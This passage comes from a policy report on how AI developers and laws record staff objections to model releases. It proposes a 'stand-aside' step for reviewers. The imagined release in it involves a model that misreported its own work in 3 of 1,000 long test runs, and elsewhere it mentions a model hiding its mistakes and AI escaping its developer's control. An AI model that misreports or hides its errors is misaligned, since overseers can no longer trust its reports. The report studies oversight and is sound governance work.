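Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the current one. Under it, Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, which describes how dangerous its models are, what the company has done about the danger, and whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff can criticise the report before executives approve it:

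1. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. The company asks for internal feedback, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report together with the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what should happen to any plans that depend on it.
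4. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board.

Of the arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI have published, this is the closest to a stand-aside. Criticism reaches decision-makers while they are still deliberating, and their superiors see it afterwards. Anthropic's directors should receive the criticism alongside the report, but the policy doesn't specify whether they get the critics' own words or a summary. A summary could leave out as much as the white paper on Iraq did.

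However, the policy does not ask anyone for a position. An employee can point out that a test was badly designed without revealing whether they think the risk is acceptable. If another employee sends no comments, the board cannot tell whether that person agrees, was busy or was afraid. The policy also does not require anyone to answer each objection. The two executives must receive the feedback, but they can approve the report without explaining why a criticism did not change it. It would be hard to tell from such a record which objections were dismissed and which were ignored, a distinction Resnick makes. The public version of the report does not have to mention the feedback.

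Employee feedback on a Risk Report also often comes late, after Anthropic has released the models it covers. Anthropic does not produce a report for each new model. Each report covers the models that are publicly available on a set date, up to 30 days before publication, plus some that only staff use. A model released just after that date could wait about seven months for its first Risk Report. If it is significantly more capable than earlier models, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis, but the policy does not extend the feedback procedure to that analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves deployment decisions, and the policy describes no feedback step for those either.

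Critics have more influence when a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already about as dangerous. The board and the trust must then both approve the report themselves, so staff feedback would presumably reach two bodies that can still refuse.

Anthropic must give the full report to at least 200 employees, and a version with few redactions to everyone with ordinary clearance. Until July 2026, its policy entitled everyone with ordinary clearance to the full report. Anthropic said it made the change because some information is sensitive and the company has grown. Wide readership helps because people cannot object to evidence they have not seen. Readers of the full report can also complain if the public version leaves out too much.

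### What Anthropic asks of outsiders

Outside reviewers for Anthropic must address whether they disagree with any of the report's main claims, and if so why. Anthropic does not ask this of its own staff. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

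This review is compulsory only in some cases, such as when the trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days, and they can arrive after the executives have decided.

Reviewers receive the report, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions, but the policy gives them no right to interview employees, so they might not learn of a tester's doubt that was left out of both the report and the feedback. OpenAI's outside testers also work under confidentiality and publication terms, which its *Strengthening safety with external testing* discusses. Private interviews with staff could give an outside assessor a better idea of how much disagreement there was, as they did for the investigators of the Starliner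 flight.

### Reporting a breach of Anthropic's policy

An employee who suspects that Anthropic has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy can report it through a separate channel, under their own name or anonymously. The company must investigate promptly, document what it finds and correct any breach it confirms. The board receives a quarterly update that includes reports Anthropic could not substantiate. If Anthropic confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

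Anthropic published the rules for this channel in December 2025. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that complaints went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer. The person who received a complaint might therefore have approved the decision it was about. Staff can now choose who receives a complaint, and the options include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Complaints about the officer's own conduct can go to a board member. Anthropic (2026) has also added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help those unsure whether they have anything to report.

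The protection is stronger than for ordinary feedback, but it applies only when there is a rule to break. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished a set of evaluations three days past the three-month limit in its policy. An employee could have reported that as a breach, even though Anthropic said the delay posed minimal risk. An employee who thought the evaluations tested for the wrong things might have had no breach to report.

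This gap has probably grown. Anthropic has replaced many of its fixed requirements with a general expectation that the company should argue convincingly that a model is safe. It had good reason to, since tests go out of date quickly. But when a policy relies on judgement, people can disagree seriously about a release without anyone having broken a rule. Anthropic also hires an outside firm about once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedures. The firm could confirm that executives received the staff's feedback, but its job doesn't include judging whether their decisions were good.

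### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's most dangerous abilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster".

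The group as a whole can therefore dissent on the record but cannot veto a release. OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decision and the reasons for it. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so they could find out if leaders went against the group's advice.

Disagreement within the group is harder to trace. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members to one-year terms and choose the chair, who makes any final decision on the group's behalf. The framework does not provide for minority opinions. If three of seven members thought a model unsafe, the file might contain only a recommendation to release it, whereas the Federal Reserve would name the three in a public statement.

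Above the chief executive is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse a decision. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes his testimony, also reports him saying that the committee had often asked for more information or data before a final review. The quoted testimony does not show whether a staff objection prompted any of these requests. But an objection that reached the committee would go to people who have used their power to slow a release, whereas the State Department officials read dissents about decisions that only the president could make.

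### OpenAI's reviews in late 2026

OpenAI changed much of this system during 2026. In May, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it meets Californian and European law. Before accepting a model's risks, the company must write down why they are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Chris Scolese's note on the shuttle certificate was conditional in the same way. But OpenAI's written justification records the company's reasons for going ahead, and the framework has no step for recording anyone's reasons against. It mentions staff who raise an alarm mainly as one of several ways OpenAI might learn of an incident.

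In August, OpenAI said its original Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. A month later it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about how risky something is. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI now thinks companies should have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It says it is working towards full safety cases.

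On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages for a model: research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the board committee oversees them.

This gives staff a natural occasion to object before anyone has announced a date for the public release. On Starliner, people had stopped arguing by the time there was a formal decision to dissent from. At OpenAI, the move from research to staff use is already a serious step, because the model leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The report does not mention any step where reviewers record their individual positions.

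OpenAI also lets any employee nominate an incident for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish it. This is the most direct route to publication among the company channels described here. But it covers only things that have already gone wrong, so a tester who expects a model to hide its mistakes after launch would have nothing to nominate until the model did so.

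### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

Staff outside the advisory group can raise concerns under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services to the company. OpenAI revised the policy in January 2026, after AIWI had shared a critical evaluation of the 2024 version with OpenAI's leaders, but OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy.

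Its definition of an *AI safety concern* is unusually wide, covering any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The examples include gaps in testing or in the launch process, and insufficient protection against known risks. A tester who thinks a model needs two more weeks of evaluation could raise that as a safety concern without accusing anyone of misconduct.

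The policy offers less encouragement to staff who simply disagree with a decision. Its guidance is to consider whether colleagues made the decision with good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This advice is reasonable and probably fits most disagreements at work. But a hesitant employee could easily take it as a reason to keep quiet, especially one who already believes that objections need solid data.

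What happens next depends on whether the report is about misconduct or about safety:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First response | OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within 2 business days | No deadline |
| Process | An investigator establishes the facts | The compliance team consults experts; not a formal investigation |
| Question | Did somebody break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
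| Update | Normally within 30 days | No deadline |
| End | OpenAI explains the outcome as openly as it can | OpenAI tells the employee that the review has ended |

An employee who reports an expenses fraud therefore gets firmer promises than one who reports a dangerous model. OpenAI says it cannot settle every safety concern to the employee's satisfaction because people can disagree about safety in good faith. That may explain why OpenAI does not promise agreement, but it does not explain why OpenAI promises neither a deadline nor written reasons.

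The compliance team's question is still useful because it could prevent an objection from getting lost. Someone outside the dispute is supposed to check that the decision-makers have what they need, and can take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. This would be less help to an employee whose managers had seen the evidence but, in the employee's view, misjudged it, because the team could conclude that the right people had made the decision.

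OpenAI bans retaliation, which it defines to include dismissal, demotion and intentionally isolating somebody for raising a concern. The rule covers some of what the MBA students feared, but it is hard to enforce. The definition also excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager could describe a reprisal as a performance problem. After some complaints, such as those about harassment, OpenAI may contact the employee 30 to 45 days later to ask about retaliation, but the policy does not promise this for safety concerns.

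Staff can avoid some of the danger by using the Integrity Line, a reporting service that OpenAI has run since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). It hides their identity but lets the compliance team send them questions, which anonymous notes don't allow. Exchanging messages through a web form is still a poor substitute for arguing in person.

AIWI's figures on US financial whistleblowers illustrate the risk of being identified. About 75% of successful cases in 2021 involved people who had first reported internally, but such people accounted for 95% of documented retaliation. An employer can hardly punish someone for a complaint it doesn't know about, so the comparison doesn't prove that internal reports are more dangerous in themselves. But a stand-aside is a named internal report, so it exposes the person making it in the same way.

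### Other developers

Less is public about other companies. In December 2025, AIWI found that four of six major AI companies did not publish their whistleblowing policies. In a later assessment, it still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not published theirs.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, at least confirmed that it had one. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, it answered that the policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees". Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, preferred not to answer. A private policy can still be a good one, and Google DeepMind may have internal procedures as thorough as Anthropic's. But outsiders can't point out weaknesses in a policy they haven't read, as AIWI did for OpenAI, and job applicants can't find out what would happen if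 they objected to a release.

A later round of the survey, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), asked companies what their policies covered. One answer option was safety concerns that "may not violate specific policies", listed separately from breaches of the law or of a company's safety framework. Four companies said they protect people who report in good faith, without requiring certainty. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they do not show how often anyone used the channels or what happened to those who did.

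### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects employees who work on the most powerful models and are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Many people in a release review would qualify, but a product engineer who noticed something alarming might not. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer's reports of illegal conduct.

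A covered employee can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a *catastrophic risk*. This is a risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also happen in one of the ways the act lists, such as the model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would not meet the definition, although it would count as a safety concern under OpenAI's policy.

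Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report such matters internally and anonymously. The developer must update the employee every month on the investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

This is the strongest duty to reply in any of the arrangements described here, and unlike the companies' own promises, it has legal force. But the reply may come too late to affect a release, because the act does not require the company to delay a launch while it responds. If an employee files a report on Monday and the company launches the model on Friday, the first update could arrive more than three weeks after the launch, and the directors might hear about the report even later.

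The table compares these channels with a stand-aside:

| | Stand-aside at a release review | Anthropic: feedback on Risk Reports | Anthropic: report of a breach | OpenAI: AI safety concern | SB 53: internal report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any disagreement with the release | Weaknesses in the risk analysis | Suspected breach of the policy | Possible harm from OpenAI's technology | Catastrophic danger or breach of the act |
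| Timing | Before the decision | Before approval of the report, often after release | Any time | Any time | Any time |
| Name | Given | Not specified | Optional | Optional | Can be withheld |
| Readers | Those deciding on the release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then board and trust | A choice of recipients; board gets quarterly updates | Compliance team and experts; sometimes leaders or board | Company, then officers and directors |
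| Reply | Only if the company adds a duty to reply | Not required | Investigation, with documented findings | Notice that the review has ended | Monthly updates |
| Publication | Up to the company | Not required | Possible if confirmed and serious | Not required | Not required |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act extends the protections of the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. Under the directive, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The feedback must cover what the company is doing about the report and why, which is closer to a reasoned answer than OpenAI's notice that a review has ended.

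The European appendix to OpenAI's policy protects more people than SB 53 does, including former employees, job applicants, contractors and volunteers. It also covers good-faith reports when it is unclear whether the company has broken the law. Going to the press is riskier because the law may protect people who do so only in limited circumstances, such as when nobody acted on an earlier report in time or when the public is in imminent danger.

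The European code of practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with disagreement. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its examples of a healthy attitude to risk inside a company include staff being able to challenge decisions about serious risks and saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. These are only examples, and the code does not oblige a company to record or answer a challenge.

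### Why the law protects warnings more than disagreement

Lawmakers had sensible reasons to focus whistleblower laws on danger and illegality. These laws let people give confidential information to outsiders and make it harder to dismiss them afterwards. If they covered every professional disagreement, almost any engineer who had argued in a meeting could challenge a later dismissal. Courts and regulators are also better at judging whether a company broke a rule than whether a model needed two more weeks of testing.

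These reasons are much weaker for a record that stays inside the company. When an employee stands aside, no secret is disclosed outside the company and no judge has to decide who was right. Companies could therefore provide what the law does not at little legal risk, though they may worry that signed objections would be awkward in a lawsuit after an accident.

The legal threshold may also distort what people report. To be sure of protection under SB 53, the tester who has seen odd behaviour in three runs out of a thousand would have to present it as evidence of a catastrophic danger, and would look alarmist if it turned out to be a fault in the test. A bold tester might exaggerate, or a cautious one stay silent, instead of reporting accurately that nobody yet knows what the runs mean.

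SB 53 protects reports to a manager, so a covered employee who stood aside over a catastrophic danger would probably already have legal protection. That protection probably would not extend to one who stood aside because the monitoring team was understaffed.

A developer could widen that protection through its own rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If that framework required executives to answer recorded dissents before a release, failing to do so would violate the act, and a covered employee who reported the violation would be protected. Anthropic's existing feedback step may not be binding in this way, because the company describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents.

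## How a stand-aside step could work at an AI developer

An AI developer could add a stand-aside step to its release review without a new law. The illustrative design below draws on the cases in earlier sections, and no company appears to use it.

1. Two working days before the review, every reviewer receives the same test results. Each privately enters "agree", "reservation" or "stand aside", gives a reason, and names an event after launch that would show the concern was right. Reviewers who agree also write down what worries them most.
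2. The chair opens the meeting by showing all the entries at once, with names. The group discusses the concerns before anyone argues for the release.
3. After the discussion, each reviewer confirms or changes their position. The permanent record contains the final entries and the number of people who changed their minds.
4. Within five working days, a named executive who has the power to delay the release accepts or rejects each stand-aside in a signed answer, with reasons. The company does not launch the model before then.
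5. The board receives the entries and answers, unedited, together with the decision.
6. After 90 days, somebody who does not report to that executive checks whether each event has happened, and tells the board and the reviewers.

The private first entry protects reviewers from the pressure that Asch's participants felt, and showing the entries together lets people with doubts find one another. Because reviewers can change their position in step 3, a tester can raise a half-formed suspicion and drop it if a colleague has a good explanation. The board reads the original text because a summary can leave out a dissent, as the white paper on Iraq did. Step 4 lets a single objector delay a launch for up to a week, which is a small power but more than most employees have now.

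### An imagined release

Suppose a company wants to release a model that works on software tasks for hours without supervision. Of its 30 reviewers, 20 first enter "agree", four enter "reservation" and six enter "stand aside". During the discussion, two of the six learn that a colleague has already run the test they wanted, and they change to a reservation. Four stand-asides remain:

| Reviewer | Reason | Event that would show the concern was right | Executive's answer | After 90 days |
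|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | The model misreported its own work in 3 of 1,000 long test runs | The same fault in more than 1 in 1,000 sampled customer tasks | Accepts, and limits tasks to two hours until testers find the cause | Nobody can tell, because the limit is still in place |
| Second tester | Nobody knows what caused those three runs | The same | The same | The same |
| Monitoring engineer | Too few people read safety alerts at weekends | An alert waits more than 24 hours | Rejects, because new staff start next month | It happened on five weekends |
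| Security specialist | Outside testers had only four days | An outsider publishes a way round the safeguards | Rejects, because the company can withdraw the model within an hour | It did not happen |

The two testers found the same problem, so the company has three concerns to answer. Three faults in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 115. If customers ran 50,000 long tasks a day, even the observed rate would mean 150 misleading reports daily. People with no power to block the release brought about a real change to it, the time limit.

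The limit also means that nobody will find out whether the testers were right. If the company scored objections only by whether the predicted event occurred, the most useful objections would look like false alarms, so the 90-day check needs a separate result for dangers that the company removed. The event that the security specialist predicted did not happen either, but that is weak evidence that the risk was small, as it was with Discovery's safe landing.

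The monitoring engineer turned out to be right, and the board can see that the executive's answer was wrong. The engineer also had to run the system the objection was about. Standing aside should not leave a safety job undone, so the company would have to agree beforehand whether the engineer would keep running the system or someone else would take over.

### Objections as evidence in court

The company's lawyers may dislike the idea because a signed warning that managers overruled is very useful to somebody suing over an accident. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called *discovery*. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) analysed about 140 documents from ten technology cases and found that courts have broad discretion to widen or narrow what companies must produce.

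Sending the objections to the board also gives shareholders a way to obtain them. Section 220 of the Delaware Code, which applies to many large American companies, lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect board minutes and the materials directors received in connection with a board decision. The company can demand confidentiality and black out unrelated passages.

*Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) combines a $25 billion privacy penalty, which Meta expects to overturn on appeal, with a $17 billion settlement over teenagers' mental health. Olson expects records of internal warnings to influence judges and juries in AI cases too. A US law protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, but legal experts told Axios that it does not cover AI models, which produce their own content.

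Fear of lawsuits can make staff stop writing things down. General Motors failed to respond to defective ignition switches that could turn a car off. A 2008 company presentation advised employees to replace "defect" with "does not perform to design" (ABA Journal, *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*). Anton Valukas, the lawyer who investigated, reported that a number of employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any (quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, 2014). A company can also protect itself by limiting its own research. A CNBC article reproduced on a blog by Currier reports that Meta began clamping down on its research teams after one of its researchers, Frances Haugen, became a whistleblower.

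But lawyers who interfere with warnings can make a company's position worse. In October 2025, in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al*, a judge of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ordered Meta to hand over messages in which its researchers passed on lawyers' advice to "remove", "block" or "limit" research about teenagers. Communications with lawyers are normally confidential, but the judge found probable cause to believe that Meta had used this advice to obscure its liability, without deciding whether it had. An appeals court declined to overturn the order in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026).

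A federal magistrate judge had taken a different view in June. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that messages from in-house lawyers urging changes to a slide deck stayed confidential, though Meta had to produce more versions of the deck. In August another federal judge said Meta had wrongly blacked out business advice from its lawyers, according to MLex (2026). An AI developer therefore could not count on keeping stand-asides secret by copying a lawyer on every one.

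Abolishing the form wouldn't keep warnings out of court either, because worried staff also write chats and private notes. In the August case, the states suing Meta showed the court an internal chat from 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that a judge quoted the personal notes of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in the order that sent Elon Musk's lawsuit to trial. Documents like these rarely include management's answer, but a stand-aside record would.

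A signed decision would make it easier to establish who had approved what. Without a written record, a court must rely on memory. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that Sam Altman, its chief executive, once told her incorrectly that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board.

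Still, a careful answer may not impress a jury. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a scenario about a car accident, and varied whether and how the manufacturer had analysed the risk. Even a sound cost-benefit analysis did not make jurors less likely to award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company. Awards were higher when the company had placed a higher value on human life in its analysis, apparently because jurors used that number as a starting point. An executive who explains why a concern does not justify a two-week delay is making a similar trade-off. The study did not test answers to employees' objections, so the effect might differ, but companies have little reason to expect the record to help them win.

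The better argument for keeping the record is that it may prevent accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would pay $1 billion in damages for an accident without a record of overruled warnings and $1.5 billion with one. The record would then lower the company's expected damages if it made an accident more than a third less likely. A company that cared only about damages might reasonably doubt that it could achieve such a large reduction. But most of the benefit of preventing accidents goes to the people who would otherwise have been hurt.

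Lawyers can reduce the legal risk without weakening the warnings. They can teach staff, before any model is reviewed, to separate what they observed from what they infer and to avoid guessing at colleagues' motives. They can also give the executive confidential legal advice in a separate document. Once a reviewer has submitted an entry, nobody else should be able to change it.

### What a director's dissent does

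American corporate law already lets company directors record a dissent that does not stop a decision. The rule is section 8.24 of the Model Business Corporation Act, which an American Bar Association committee maintains as a template for state laws. By default, it treats a director who is present when the board acts as having assented.

The North Carolina General Assembly's version gives directors three ways to avoid this. They can object at the start to holding the meeting, have their dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or give written notice of it before the meeting ends or immediately afterwards. A director who voted in favour cannot claim to have dissented. The Massachusetts Legislature has enacted a similar rule under the same number.

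A dissent matters most when directors may be held liable for a decision. Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. Orgs. Code Section 22.227* reproduces a Texas rule for such decisions, which include certain distributions of a corporation's assets. Under the rule, a director who kept quiet is presumed to have agreed, and a dissent recorded in the minutes is evidence to the contrary. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *HC-1.6.2* (2019) makes directors of the firms the bank licenses responsible for ensuring that the minutes include any serious concern they cannot resolve.

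These rules protect the dissenter and put pressure on everyone else, because a director who stays silent has taken a position. Unedited stand-asides could put similar pressure on an AI developer's board. A director who reads that nobody knows why a model misreports its own work can either ask for a better answer or let the release pass and have to explain why later. Some directors might prefer not to know, so the company should send them the objections automatically.

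For employees, however, silence should not count as agreement, because most reviewers only advise on the decision, whereas directors share in making it. If managers announced that 26 of the 30 reviewers had not stood aside, they could make the imagined release look like a collective choice and spread the blame for an accident. They might also tell the monitoring engineer that standing aside had settled the matter.

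The form could guard against this by stating that an entry of any kind is not consent to the release, that a missing entry means nothing, and that someone who stands aside may still press for delay or report a danger elsewhere. The executive would sign a statement accepting responsibility for the decision. Managers could still boast about the 26, but the board would have a document that contradicted them.

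### Small teams and a proposal for a government AGI project

Leaving names off the form would do little to hide the two testers' identities, because nobody else ran the long tests. If only one of them had objected, a manager guessing between them would have been right half the time.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a partial remedy for a different kind of AI developer in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The developer would be a project under direct US government control to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. The project would have a dissent channel modelled on the NRC's Differing Professional Opinion, with a similar three-person panel and right of appeal. A surrogate could represent dissenters who wanted to stay anonymous, and members of the internal audit team might sit on the panels.

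Hastings-Woodhouse wants the channel to resolve dissents as well as report them, because disputes about unsafe models are likely to be technical. The illustrative design above only partly meets this aim, since an executive must answer a dissent but no independent panel investigates it. A company could send the hardest cases to such a panel, though this would lengthen the delay.

The proposal also gives staff much more than a right to object. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, and increasingly senior people would have to approve continuing the halt. Before staff could use a new model internally, the board would have to approve it by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that somebody might use the power to halt to sabotage the project, and offers a right to request a pause as an alternative. Such a project would rely less on dissent than would a company where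 executives decide alone. The proposal draws on expert interviews and practice in other industries, but it is so far only a design.

At a company, a surrogate would protect the security specialist better than it would protect the testers, because several colleagues might have shared the specialist's worry. Making objections less conspicuous might help the testers. In the illustrative design, everyone has to write down a worry, including people who agree with the release, so the testers' worries would be two of 30. A senior researcher could also sign with them. The company could later compare the pay and promotions of people who stood aside with those of similar colleagues, though with four stand-asides per release it might take years to see a pattern.

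### When standing aside becomes routine

If four people stood aside from every release, executives might come to expect it and stop paying attention. Suppose one release in ten is dangerous, and somebody stands aside from 90% of the dangerous releases and 20% of the safe ones. An executive who learns that somebody has stood aside should then raise their estimate of the chance that the release is dangerous from 10% to 33%. If staff grow used to the option and somebody stands aside from 80% of the safe releases, the estimate should rise only to 11%.

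If the company tried to discourage trivial stand-asides, it would probably discourage tentative ones too. It would do better to ignore the total and read the reasons. A reason such as "Nobody knows what caused those three runs" is informative however many other people have stood aside. Over time, the 90-day checks would also show which kinds of concern tend to come true. If a monitoring engineer warns that alerts will wait too long, and this often proves correct, the next such warning deserves more attention.

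The checks could make people cautious. A reviewer who expects colleagues to remember a failed prediction may wait for better evidence before objecting. Newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee seem to have become warier in a similar way once they expected outsiders to read their words. Managers should therefore keep the results out of performance reviews. The executive's answers need checking too, because with a release every month and four stand-asides each time, the executive would write 48 answers a year and might start to copy old ones. Directors could pick a few answers at random and ask the objectors whether they addressed the objection.

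### Measuring whether it works

A count of stand-asides leaves out worried people who stayed silent. To estimate their number, an outside organisation could run an anonymous poll before each review, asking whether the release should wait. The company would then compare the number who said yes with the number who objected on the record.

Suppose that in the last review before the new step, 10 of 30 people said in the poll that the release should wait, and one objected in writing. In the imagined release, 12 say it should wait and four stand aside. The share of worried staff who go on record rises from 10% to 33%, but with so few people, the difference could easily be chance. The model might also have been more worrying, or the executive more tolerant, and a before-and-after comparison could not separate these from the effect of the step.

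A trial could test whether a stand-aside step brings out staff objections. The company, or several together, would randomly choose some teams to use the step while others kept their usual review. Assigning whole teams makes sense because people in the same meeting would influence one another. The trial would use the poll and the written record to measure both groups before and after the change.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 10% of worried staff go on record under the usual review and the step raises this to 25%. The standard formula for the number of worried staff in each group is

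n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

Here a is 0.10, b is 0.25, and p is their average, 0.175. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is about 100 worried staff per group.

That figure assumes that people decide independently, which members of the same team are unlikely to do. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of worried people in each team and r measures how alike they are. With ten per team:

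| Within-team correlation (r) | Worried staff per group | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 145 | 15 |
| 0.23 | 307 | 31 |

The last row uses the share of variation in employees' beliefs about speaking up that Knoll and colleagues found between teams. Whether people go on record may vary less between teams than their beliefs do, but a trial planned around 0.05 could be too small.

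If 40% of reviewers were worried, as in the imagined release, each group would need about 360 reviewers to include 145 worried staff. Few companies have that many people in release reviews at once. One company could instead compare successive releases, but with 12 worried reviewers each time and a correlation of 0.05, it would need about 13 releases with the step and 13 without. The same people would also attend many of the reviews, and what they learned in one would affect how they behaved in the next.

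The trial would also have to track requests for delay, to catch substitution. Suppose four people stand aside, three of whom would otherwise have kept quiet and one of whom would have pressed for delay. At the starting values of the simple model at the beginning of the report, one substitution cancels out two surfaced concerns, so the step would still do some good. If two would have kept quiet and two would have pressed for delay, the step would do more harm than good, even though the record would still contain four stand-asides.
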